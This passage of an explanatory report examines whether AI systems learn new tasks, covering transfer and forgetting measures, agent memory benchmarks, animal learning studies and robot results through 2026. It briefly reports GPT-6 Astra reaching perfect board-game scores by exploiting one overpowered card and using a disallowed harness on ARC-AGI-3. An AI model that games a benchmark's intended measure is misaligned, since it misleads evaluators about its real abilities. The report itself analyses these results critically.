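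Researchers could test whether practice games help a model with other kinds of tasks. They could train only one of two copies of a model on the games, then give both copies a different kind of task. Some current models' skills seem narrow. For example, Meta's Muse Spark Open did far better on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles than in ARC-AGI-3's games.

Astra is harder to judge. It did extremely well on secret games whose mechanics mostly differed from those of the public ones, so it can clearly learn new games across a fairly wide range. If OpenAI trained it on a large collection of similar games, the secret games were new examples of a familiar kind. Otherwise, they were much closer to a new kind of game, and the result is considerably more impressive. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing what sorts of games it used in training.

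## Whether learning lasts and helps with the next task

Even if every game in ARC-AGI-3 was new to GPT-6 Astra, its scores show only how well it learned within each game. The dog in the story learned fetch some weeks before hide-and-seek, so we can also ask whether fetch helped it learn hide-and-seek, and whether it can still fetch afterwards. Answering these questions requires a series of tasks and another learner for comparison.

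### The dog and its twin

The best comparison is with a twin that is the same in every way except that it never learned to fetch. Suppose the first dog brings the ball back on 90% of throws. Both dogs then play 50 games of hide-and-seek, after which the first dog wins 70% of its games and the twin wins 60%. When the owner throws the ball again, the first dog brings it back only 75% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

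*Forward transfer* is the learner's lead over its twin on the new task, here 70 − 60 = +10 percentage points. *Backward transfer* is the change in the old skill after the new task, here 75 − 90 = −15 points. For a series of *T* tasks, *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) averages these differences:

forward transfer = [1/(*T* − 1)] × Σ [*R*(*i*, *i*) − *R*ind(*i*)], for *i* from 2 to *T*

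backward transfer = [1/(*T* − 1)] × Σ [*R*(*T*, *i*) − *R*(*i*, *i*)], for *i* from 1 to *T* − 1

*R*(*i*, *j*) is a model's score on task *j* just after training on task *i*, and *R*ind(*i*) is the score on task *i* of an otherwise identical model trained only on that task.

*Savings* measures speed instead, as the share of practice that the earlier task made unnecessary:

savings = (twin's trials − learner's trials) / twin's trials

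If the first dog needs 50 games to reach 70% and the twin needs 80, savings are 30/80, or 37.5%. If the first dog instead needed 100 games because it kept leaving its hiding place to fetch, savings would be −25%. The formula leaves out the fetch lessons, which is reasonable if the owner wanted a dog that fetches anyway.

Savings can be large even when forward transfer is zero. If both dogs end up winning 95% of their games but one gets there in half the time, only savings will show the difference.

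Papers also define forward transfer differently. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software, uses the average score on later tasks before any training on them, without subtracting a twin's score. If both dogs win 20% of their first games by luck, this measure gives a forward transfer of 20%, even though learning fetch didn't help.

If the twin slept through those weeks, it also missed a lot of practice at watching its owner and responding to praise. Comparing the dog with a twin that had learned an unrelated trick would make it easier to tell whether learning fetch was what helped.

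### Why a second task damages the first

In 1989, according to the historical summary in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), research on networks that learned one task after another showed that new training could overwrite earlier knowledge. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A network with only two weights is enough to produce it. Let this one decide whether the dog should run to its owner:

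urge to run = *w*₁ × (owner in sight) + *w*₂ × (ball in mouth)

Each input is 1 if true and 0 if not. When the dog is on its way back in fetch, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 1. The two weights start at zero, and training raises them to 0.5 each because the inputs always occur together. When the dog is hiding, it can see its owner but has no ball, and the right answer is 0. Training on hiding alone therefore lowers *w*₁, the weight on seeing the owner, to 0. It leaves *w*₂, the weight on having the ball, at 0.5, because the ball input is 0 and that weight doesn't affect the error. The dog now hides perfectly, but its urge to bring back the ball has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

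The network could do both tasks correctly with *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1. Training didn't find those values because no hiding lesson revealed a mistake in fetching. In a large model, each of billions of weights may contribute to many skills, so the damage is much harder to predict and may affect a skill nobody thinks to retest.

Researchers proposed several remedies in 2016 and 2017. *Replay* mixes old examples into the new training, which would lead to the right weights in this case. *Regularisation* penalises changes to weights that were important for the old task. If the penalty were as strong as the effect of the new training, *w*₁ would stop at 0.25 and the dog would be a quarter wrong at both tasks. Other methods gave the network new parts for each task, or trained it to keep giving its old answers.

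*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) calculated at every training step how the earlier tasks would change the weights. It reported much better results than elastic weight consolidation, a well-known form of regularisation, and in one series of image tasks the later training improved performance on the first task. But protecting old skills doesn't necessarily help with new ones. On a similar series, the 2020 paper measured forward transfer of 6.1 points for its own method and 0.17 points, indistinguishable from zero, for elastic weight consolidation.

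### How current systems carry experience forward

Most of today's agents avoid this damage by leaving the weights unchanged. They save notes, files and reusable instructions, and reread them in later sessions. This fails when the notes are bad. Auditors found that agents playing a board game over and over left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies.

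As notes pile up, the system has to choose which ones to read. A retrieval system stores memories separately and looks up those that seem relevant. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested one called Mem0, which extracts memories at each step and retrieves the ten that best match the next step. This search can miss a useful memory that doesn't look relevant. For example, a dog with this kind of memory might learn during fetch to watch where people are looking, but never retrieve that lesson when the new task is about hiding.

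If a model changed its weights during use, it wouldn't need to look anything up, but it would again risk forgetting. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model that adjusts its own weights. The difficulty is working out which of 27 billion weights to change. Fan and colleagues gave the model a broken version of itself to repair, and the repairs worked better in larger models. Downes thinks the paper may one day count as a turning point. However, repairing a fault that researchers introduced falls far short of learning a new task, because the model had the skill before.

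According to Sequoia Capital, Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed base their view that forgetting can be fixed on the ideas behind their algorithm, *continual backpropagation*. The algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used parts of the network so that the network doesn't lose the ability to learn.

A model can also write its own training data, for example by turning a document or a record of its own attempts into hundreds of questions and answers. This helps because a single experience is usually too little to train on. But if the model has drawn the wrong lesson, it will train on that lesson hundreds of times, and the extra training, like any training, can make it forget what it learned earlier. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

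### Getting better at the same task

A system that learns nothing from repeating a game probably won't take much from it into a different one. In July 2026, models seemed unable to learn even from repetition. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test in which models played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game that takes people two to four hours per playthrough. The models could take notes, and only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted. They showed no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs. They also tried few of the possible decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score.

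*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from Epoch AI, tests whether models score higher on two playthroughs of a game when they first get eight practice playthroughs. In July, practice either made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting, and other leading models two or three more.

Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch had banned the card in September because it wanted to measure broader learning than the discovery of a single trick, though it acknowledged that the tactic was legitimate and that its best human player had used it too.

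More attempts can also raise a best score by luck. To control for this, ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each with 12 hours per task. The model either worked continuously, keeping its files and feedback, or made six two-hour attempts from scratch, with only the best one counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1, so the model was using its experience. *EdgeBench* also measured how much models improved in their first two hours on 18 tasks where they started at similar levels. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the leading models' gains doubled about every three months.

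### A series of related tasks

Asawa and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether agents learn over a series of tasks in six fields, including sales forecasting, poker and software engineering. In one series, an agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with deliberately obscure names. It could make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scored higher the fewer it used. An agent that worked out the naming scheme early would need fewer queries later. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so some of what the agent had learned became wrong.

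The control was the same system with its memory wiped before every question. The researchers expressed the benefit of memory as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.2 out of 1 without memory and 0.4 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, a gain of 25.4%, when it kept the whole conversation. Its gain was 18.2% when it had to rely on its own notes.

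Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full conversation works better than dedicated memory systems. That is broadly true of total scores, but the results vary by model. GPT-5.4 gained about 20% both with the full conversation and with Mem0, a dedicated memory system, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes than with the full conversation. The gains were also concentrated in a few fields. In poker and software engineering, even the best system did about as well without its memory.

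These agents' weights never changed, so they couldn't lose the skills stored there, but old knowledge could still mislead them. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Even an agent with accurate notes could make the same mistake by relying on them after the situation had changed.

In October the *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of models and harnesses on 120 jobs, each with five connected assignments. In one job, the agent had to compare two versions of a processor design, diagnose a bug, adapt the fix to the old version, check its security and write a notice for customers. With one chance to revise each failed submission, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 jobs.

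These results are useful evidence about long jobs but provide little evidence about learning. The median system passed the first assignment in 62.5% of jobs and all five in only 8.3%, but later assignments had longer checklists, and failing one ended the job. The researchers note that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a separate run that resets the agent's memory before each job.

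The order of tasks also affects the result. *PATH-Bench* (2026) estimates this effect by showing a model one solved task as an example and measuring how much the example helps with another task. A pool of 120 tasks has 14,280 ordered pairs, so having an agent learn every pair in full would take a lot of compute. Researchers can use the estimates to design task sequences that test for transfer and forgetting.

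### Faster starts, similar finishes

The best test of whether agents learn later tasks faster is *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. The agents usually had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a solution. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout the series, while another started afresh on every problem. The researchers hid the test scores until the end and gave the datasets neutral names so that the agents wouldn't recognise them.

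Speed is measured by averaging the score of the best solution found so far over the whole time allowed. Suppose an agent with experience has 30 minutes and finds its first solution, worth 80 points, after 6 minutes. If it finds nothing better later, its average is 80 × 24/30 = 64. The same agent without experience averages 40 if it takes 15 minutes to find an equally good solution. Experience has then raised the average by 24 points and cut the time needed by 60%, although the final solutions are equally good.

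The table shows how many points the copy with experience gained over its twin:

| Model | First solution | Average over time | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. Agents with experience led their inexperienced twins by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through and 1.2 at the deadline. Most of the lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner. Kimi K3 did so 9.2 minutes before its twin, and Sonnet 4.6 was 8.6 minutes ahead. Once Qin and colleagues removed the effects of both the head start and the quality of the first solution, no agent still had an advantage. Agents with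 experience could also reuse their old code, which may explain some of the time saved.

The smaller gains are uncertain. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gains in average score over time varied by up to 7.14 points between repeats. GPT-5.4's gain of 3.0 points could therefore be due to chance, but the gains of about 21 points are probably real.

Qin and colleagues also tested how much the agents' notes helped. In a series of problems about forecasting in energy systems, the agent started each problem in a fresh session with summaries of its earlier experiments, summaries from an unrelated series, or no summaries. Relevant summaries gave three of the four agents better first solutions than unrelated ones did, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but made the same three slower to find good solutions overall. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated summaries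 improved the final solution by similar amounts, perhaps because the useful part was general advice about running experiments.

Experience sometimes made performance worse. Very specific summaries of it led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model.

These experiments show that agents from mid-2026 could learn a related task faster with experience than without it. Neither Qin and colleagues nor the *Continual Learning Exam* tested GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. The tasks within each series were also much more alike than fetch and hide-and-seek are.

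### Do notes count as learning?

In the experiments that gave agents a series of tasks, the weights stayed fixed. Whether the agents learned anything then depends on what counts as part of the learner. The *Continual Learning Exam* uses a definition that includes notes:

(θ′, *s*′) = *U*(θ, *s*, *e*)

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for everything the system stores outside them, and *e* for its experience. The update procedure *U* can change the weights, the store or both. An agent with fixed weights learns if it changes its store in a way that improves its later work.

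The best argument for this view is that people want learning to improve what a system does next, and comparing the system with a twin measures this wherever the improvement is stored. Notes also have the advantage that people can read and correct them, and a new note about hide-and-seek can't damage a fetching skill stored in the weights. Any copy of the model can use the notes at once, much as Novamente hoped its dogs would share their tricks. But according to AI Engineer's account of a conference talk, Asawa said that remembering a fact doesn't necessarily show learning that improves future performance. A dog that records where the children hid has learned something about the game only if it then searches better.

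The best argument against learning through notes is that the network reading them hasn't changed since the first day. It has to turn the words into skill again every time, and much of a skill may be impossible to put into words, which is also Patel's complaint about AI editors. Epoch AI tested this fairly directly with its board game in July 2026, when it gave models all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21 and remained far below the expert's 20. Their own poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, since the models couldn't make full use of good notes either.

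That evidence has become weaker. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, though it left less for the player to work out. Models have also improved a great deal since July.

Notes can also leave out things that matter. *EdgeBench* compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that could save the same kinds of files. After 12 hours, the version that could keep a million tokens in its current session still led the one limited to 200,000 by 4.4 points. This is evidence against relying on short notes, but it doesn't show that a system must change its weights to learn, because the extra information was in the session.

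Notes should count as learning when they make a system better at later tasks than an identical system without them. Otherwise we would have to say that Sonnet 4.6 learned nothing from earlier problems, even though they made its later solutions 7.6 points better. Critics have a stronger case when they say that notes don't yet do what practice does for a person, since most of the agents in that experiment started sooner but had no better final results. Neither Asawa and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues tried weight updates, so we don't know whether those would have helped more.

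## Animals and robots learning new tasks

The story of the dog that takes up hide-and-seek is easy to believe because real pets seem to do such things. Michael Brecht, a neuroscientist at the Humboldt University of Berlin, got the idea of trying the game with rats from YouTube videos of pets playing with their owners. He and his colleagues Annika Reinhold, Juan Ignacio Sanguinetti-Scheck and Konstantin Hartmann published the result in *Science* in 2019 as "Behavioral and Neural Correlates of Hide and Seek in Rats."

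### Rats that learned both roles

Yong's *The Game That Made Rats Jump for Joy* (2019) describes how Reinhold, then a master's student, trained six adolescent rats. She spent a month getting them used to her and to a room of about 30 square metres, furnished with boxes and barriers. She stroked, tickled and chased them with her hands.

She then taught them to seek. She put a rat in an open box, stood in plain view elsewhere, and tickled the rat if it came to her. Once it did so reliably, she hid partly, then completely while the rat watched, and finally hid while the box was closed. To teach hiding, she rewarded a rat for leaving the box, then for running to another part of the room, then for finding a hiding place and staying there. She always rewarded the rats with tickling and play, never with food or water.

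All six rats learned to seek, and five also learned to hide. Yong reports that this took a couple of weeks. According to Animal Scene, another experimenter trained four more rats, and all of them became good players, so the result didn't depend on Reinhold being unusually good with rats.

Reinhold coached the rats by dividing the game into small steps, deciding when each rat was ready for the next one, and rewarding progress. Even during the game, the person prompted a rat to hide by crouching beside the box as the rat came out, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). The experiment shows that an animal can quickly learn both roles in hide-and-seek with a patient teacher, which the dog in the story did not have.

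The rats also already behaved in ways that helped them learn the game. Sanguinetti-Scheck told Yong that animals, even monkeys, can take months to learn a laboratory task, but that these tasks are usually things like using a joystick. Hiding, finding companions and switching roles are already part of how rats play. Brecht suggests, in a press release by Weigmann, that the game lets rats practise behaviour that mattered in their evolution. The rats were also at a playful age, since training began when they were three weeks old, according to Gizmodo.

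### Did the rats follow the game?

The rats used a box as a cue, seeking if it was closed at the start of a round and hiding if it was open. As seekers, they searched systematically and began with places where the person had hidden before. As hiders, they chose opaque boxes over transparent ones and made less noise. After a person found them, they often ran off and hid again, which delayed the tickling.

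Rats like dark, enclosed places anyway, so a rat might choose an opaque box without considering what the seeker can see. Hiding again is more interesting because Reinhold hadn't taught it and it postponed the reward, but a rat that simply enjoys being chased might do the same. Brecht said the set-up could be used to investigate whether rats can take another player's perspective, so that question remains open. One test would be to move the seeker from the door to the window and see whether the rat moves to the other side of its barrier.

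Bagi, Brecht and Sanguinetti-Scheck (2022), in *Unsupervised discovery of behaviorally relevant brain states in rats playing hide-and-seek*, analysed brain recordings from 13 sessions with four rats. They recorded up to 31 neurons at a time from the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions and social play. Their software sorted the activity into a small number of recurring states without any information about what the rat was doing. When they compared the states with the videos, they found that the same states recurred at the same phases of the game. One state occurred mainly while the rat sat in the closed box and was mostly absent from hiding rounds.

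The match was far better than chance, so the rats' brain activity did differ between phases of the game. But a rat with no idea of how the phases fit together would also show different activity in each one if it reacted separately to a closing lid, an open room and a hand picking it up. Bagi and colleagues call the game "a simple version of hide-and-seek".

### The horse that read its questioner

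A person took part in every round of the rats' game, and people can help an animal without meaning to. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, a retired teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping his hoof, five times for 3 + 2. A committee of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Hans could answer strangers even when von Osten was away.

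The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans usually answered correctly when the questioner knew the answer, but nearly always failed when the questioner didn't. He also failed when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner.

Pfungst worked out that Hans was responding to small movements people didn't know they were making. After asking a question, they leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads a little, and he stopped. Pfungst took the horse's part and could often tap out a number someone else was thinking of by watching for the same movements.

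Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, had learned to read cues from his questioners, a difficult skill that nobody had set out to teach him. More performances would not have revealed this, because his answers were right. Pfungst had to test him with questioners who didn't know the answer or whom he couldn't see.

People could also have given the rats unintended help, more easily when the rats were hiding than when they were seeking. A hiding rat sets off with the person crouching beside its box, in full view. A seeking rat can't see the person, so it can't read their posture, though it might hear or smell them. With a language model, whoever writes the harness could give this sort of unintended help.

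### Monkeys that learned how to learn

The American psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment in 1949 in which nobody taught the animals the rule, even by accident. A monkey chose between two objects that differed in features like size, colour or shape, and the food was always under the same one. After a few trials, Harlow started a new problem with two new objects. The monkeys worked through 344 problems.

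The first choice in each problem has to be a guess, but its result shows which object is correct. If there was food, the monkey should choose the same object again, and if there wasn't, it should switch. The textbook site Intropsych explains the logic with two doors, where an animal that has worked out the rule should make no errors after the first trial.

On the first 8 problems, the monkeys were right on 52% of second trials, hardly better than tossing a coin. On the last 112 problems they were right more than 90% of the time. A rough calculation shows how large this change is. Suppose a monkey uses the rule on a share *q* of problems and guesses on the rest. Then

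accuracy on the second trial = *q* + (1 − *q*)/2

An accuracy of 52% means the monkeys used the rule on about 4% of problems, and 90% means they used it on about 80%.

Harlow called this a *learning set*, also known as learning to learn. Each new problem used different objects, so remembering earlier objects didn't help. The monkeys carried over a way of using the first trial. AdA did something very similar with its hidden rules in 2023. The monkeys needed at most 232 problems to reach 90%, whereas DeepMind gave AdA a pool of 25 billion training tasks. However, AdA's tasks were much more varied, and its network had to learn from scratch what an object is.

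Every problem Harlow gave his monkeys was a choice between two objects, so the new problems closely resembled the old ones, as they did with AdA. His result is excellent evidence that practice can help an animal learn similar tasks faster, but it doesn't show whether the monkeys would also have learned hide-and-seek faster.

### Robots that learn from practice and from people

In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, put a four-legged robot on its back and let it work out how to move. It learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without practising in a simulator first. Like MuZero, its program learned to predict the results of its own actions, then used those predictions to practise. When the researchers started pushing the robot, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back on its feet.

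The robot learned to walk from its own experience. But the researchers chose the goal and wrote a reward for getting upright, standing and moving forward, so the robot, like the Atari players, didn't have to discover what the goal was.

Robots that handle objects usually get more help. A person steers the robot's arms through a task many times, and the robot's network trains on the recordings. In June 2025 Google DeepMind said that its Gemini Robotics On-Device model could adapt to a new task with as few as 50 to 100 such demonstrations. The model does learn, and from far less data than earlier systems needed. But unlike Reinhold's rats, which were never shown how to hide, it learns from a person's complete solutions to the task.

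Skills can also pass from one robot body to another. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Apollo, a humanoid robot, could do tasks that had appeared in training only with ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2, which could adapt to new bodies in a few hours. In these cases the model was using a new body for tasks it had already learned.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* makes the stronger claim that the model can handle many kinds of task, including some absent from its training. Taken at face value, this means doing an unfamiliar task at the first attempt, as XLand's agent did. It doesn't require the robot to improve with experience. How unfamiliar the tasks were depends on what else the training included. For example, packing a box may be fairly easy for a robot that has packed a thousand bags.

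The next version followed on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. 宋子乔 (2026), in the Chinese report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, writes that the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette.

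The most widely reported result came from Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from a bin and sorted them into containers in the order the production line needed them. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. The head of Apptronik, the robot's maker, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped very little on the real production line.

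The robot had therefore learned the job before it reached the line, through training that people arranged for that purpose. This is useful in a factory, where robots don't need to work out their duties for themselves. The companies describe the project as a proof of concept. They haven't disclosed the number of trials, so the 96% success rate could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000.

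### Language models in control

General-purpose language models have recently become good at controlling robots, though their developers built them mainly for other work. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes a September 2026 demonstration in which an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm, gave it some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The painting was remarkably good after five iterations. This looks like improvement through practice, but the evidence is a single picture that an OpenAI employee chose and publicised.

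*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 25 November 2026) describes a more careful test, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, watering plants and putting laundry into a washing machine.

Each model began with five practice episodes per task. It could keep only the notes, code and other files it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Every scene started from a fresh copy of those files, so nothing the model learned in one scored scene could help in the next. Partial success earned some points:

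| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, including the conveyor task, where it had to fit a part onto a moving cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 episodes the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack.

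This test addresses learning more directly than the Mercedes pilot does. Each model started without demonstrations for these scenes, tried things out and wrote down what worked. But its score reflects both what it learned in practice and what it already knew. In the chess task, it had to find a checkmate in one move, which it could do from pretraining, and then move the piece with a hand it had controlled for only a few episodes. Comparing the model with a copy that had no practice, as in the twin experiments on savings, would separate the two. Artificial Analysis also told the models the goal of each task.

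Results on physical robots are improving quickly too. In Ember-0, a test used by the robotics company XDOF, a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and, two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model was the first AI in the test to tie a knot in a rope and the first to unfold a T-shirt. Earlier systems had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

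The gain came from replacing one model with another. A robot that doubled its own score over two months of practice would be much better evidence of learning. Some Ember-0 tasks do require working out a method, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. A model that solves one of these on its first attempt has solved a problem, even if it retains nothing from the attempt.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several such tests into an index. On this index, the best system's abilities grew more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after growing 2.4-fold in the previous year. Language models ranked first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground, which evaluates robot models for developers, notes that the robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

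None of these experiments shows a robot learning a new game by itself. The closest to a robot playmate may be Google DeepMind's 2024 table-tennis robot, which beat many amateur players, but its developers built and trained it for that game. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents existed only in a simulation. In every robot result here, people chose the task and defined success through a reward, a demonstration or an instruction. A robot that noticed children playing hide-and-seek, worked out the rules and joined in would be doing something that none of these robots did.

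### Does the learner need a body?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed teaching a machine somewhat as people teach a child, and wrote that there was no need to be too concerned about its legs or eyes. He gave the example of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. He thought her education showed that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

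The other side can also cite Keller, who famously grasped what words were while water ran over one hand and her teacher spelled "water" into the other. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that an intelligent system has to ground its ideas in the physical world by sensing and acting. He also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and perceive their surroundings than to add language and reasoning. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move and perceive.

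AI has developed in almost the reverse order. In 2026, language models were proving theorems but still couldn't load a washing machine. This supports Brooks's view that handling the physical world is hard, but contradicts the idea that reasoning has to be built on that ability. Playground's ranking also counts against his view, since the systems that control robots best did most of their learning without a body.

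A defender of Brooks can reply that language models got their knowledge from people who did have bodies. Someone had to see a tilted kettle spill before anyone could write about it. On this view, models should do well at tasks people have written a lot about and badly at tasks people learn by touch, such as gathering up a wet towel, which few people could describe exactly. The results partly fit this prediction. But the same models improved very quickly at handling rope and cloth in the autumn of 2026, so touch may be less of a barrier than it seemed.

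Richard Sutton thinks a learner has to act and find out what happens, so learning from text alone is not enough. By this standard the learner doesn't need a physical body, though this dispute often treats the two requirements as one. A program can act and see the results in a video game as well as in a kitchen, so a simulated dog would be enough. GPT-6 Astra did this in ARC-AGI-3 with a handful of keys.

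That seems right for the question of whether AI can learn an unfamiliar task. Requiring a physical robot would make failures hard to interpret, since a robot that drops every sock may still understand the task of doing laundry. But testing the claim that AI can learn whatever a dog can learn does require a robot, because much of what dogs learn is how to use their bodies. A program could win every round of hide-and-seek on a screen and still be unable to move a robot behind a real sofa without knocking things over.

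## How researchers decide that a result is a breakthrough

If a robot joined the children's game and played well, its makers would probably call it a breakthrough. They might mean that they had found a new idea about how to build a machine that learns. They might mean that the robot could do something no machine had done before, whether or not the ideas behind it were new. Or they might mean that it had passed a threshold somebody had set, such as winning half its rounds against six-year-olds. A result can be a breakthrough in one sense but not another, and people who disagree about the results of 2026 often mean different things by the word.

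### Ideas, capabilities and thresholds

The competition results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026 were a breakthrough mainly because four teams passed the 85% threshold on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, no team had won the prize for reaching 85% in 2024 or 2025. A commercial model, Claude Fable 5, had already passed 85% in June, so the capability was no longer new, but the teams showed that open code could do it offline on limited hardware.

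Sarah Constantin, who argued in 2017 that neural networks lacked concepts, expected human-level AI to need a conceptual breakthrough. To show what she meant, she roughly sorted past advances into major and minor ones. The major advances were neural networks themselves, which she dated to 1957, and *backpropagation*, the procedure for calculating how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. The minor advances were particular network designs, such as LSTMs (1997), which carry information along a sequence, convolutional networks (1998), which suit images, and neural Turing machines (2016), which can read from and write to a separate memory.

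It is hard to name an idea as big as backpropagation behind the results of 2026. Companies rarely publish how they train their best models, so GPT-6 Astra might depend on such an idea that OpenAI has not disclosed. The competition entries are easier to judge because their code is open. Frieder describes a top-ranked entry as a collection of modest improvements. Several agents write programs for a puzzle, and another component revises their answers. Removing parts of the language model and storing the rest less precisely made it small enough for the permitted hardware, and a smaller helper model speeds up its text generation. Frieder concludes that there is "no silver bullet". On Constantin's scale, these improvements are good engineering, which ranks below minor advances.

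The scale is a poor guide to an idea's consequences, though. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, also appeared in 2017. As a network design, it would count as minor, yet it made possible the rapid growth in language models over the following years. *Chain-of-thought prompting* (getting a model to write out its steps) dates from 2022 and isn't a network design. It led to models that reason before answering, a technology that ARC Prize called "on par with the invention of LLMs" in December 2025.

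The results of 2026 are therefore best described as a large new capability, with several thresholds passed and no major new idea that outsiders can identify. Gaining this capability without such an idea counts against Constantin's forecast to the extent that the capability is general. The lack of a new idea is no reason to doubt the capability, since a virtual dog could learn hide-and-seek even if its makers had only combined a hundred known methods.

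ARC Prize (2024) described its first competition as an experiment to find out whether AGI needed new ideas. Four teams have now passed 85% on its puzzles, apparently without a major new idea. This doesn't settle whether AGI needs one, because the foundation never equated solving the puzzles with AGI.

### How a claim wins acceptance

The simplest way to settle a claim is to agree beforehand on what would count. In the spring of 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* specified that an AI would beat the test if it matched or exceeded human action efficiency, averaged across all the private games, which it would be seeing for the first time. In September, ARC Prize announced that GPT-6 Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" on this measure.

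Strictly, Astra hadn't met the definition, because it had played only the semi-private games, not the fully private ones. It had also used the Provider Adapter, although the paper had ruled out harnesses for official scores. These are small objections, because Astra beat the human baseline on nearly all levels and both sets of games come from the same designers. But they show that even a carefully written threshold can soon need interpretation.

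Prize rules also serve purposes other than measuring performance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but doesn't win the Grand Prize, because entries must run offline and entrants must publish their code. ARC Prize will carry the prize over to the next annual competition. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation had guaranteed the Grand Prize to the best team of 2026 because it was the track's final year. Winning it therefore didn't by itself show that anyone had passed 85%, although four teams had.

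Many breakthrough claims have no agreed threshold to meet, and people accept them because an outsider tested the system on secret problems. OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case. In December 2024 the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted ARC Prize, which called o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". People would not have been as confident in the result if OpenAI had reported its own score on the public puzzles.

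In November 2025, The Decoder reported a claim by the company Poetiq that its system had beaten the human average of 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq had tested the system on public puzzles. In ARC Prize's results the following month, a Poetiq system scored 54%. The two set-ups may have differed, but the later score was below the human average that had made the first claim newsworthy.

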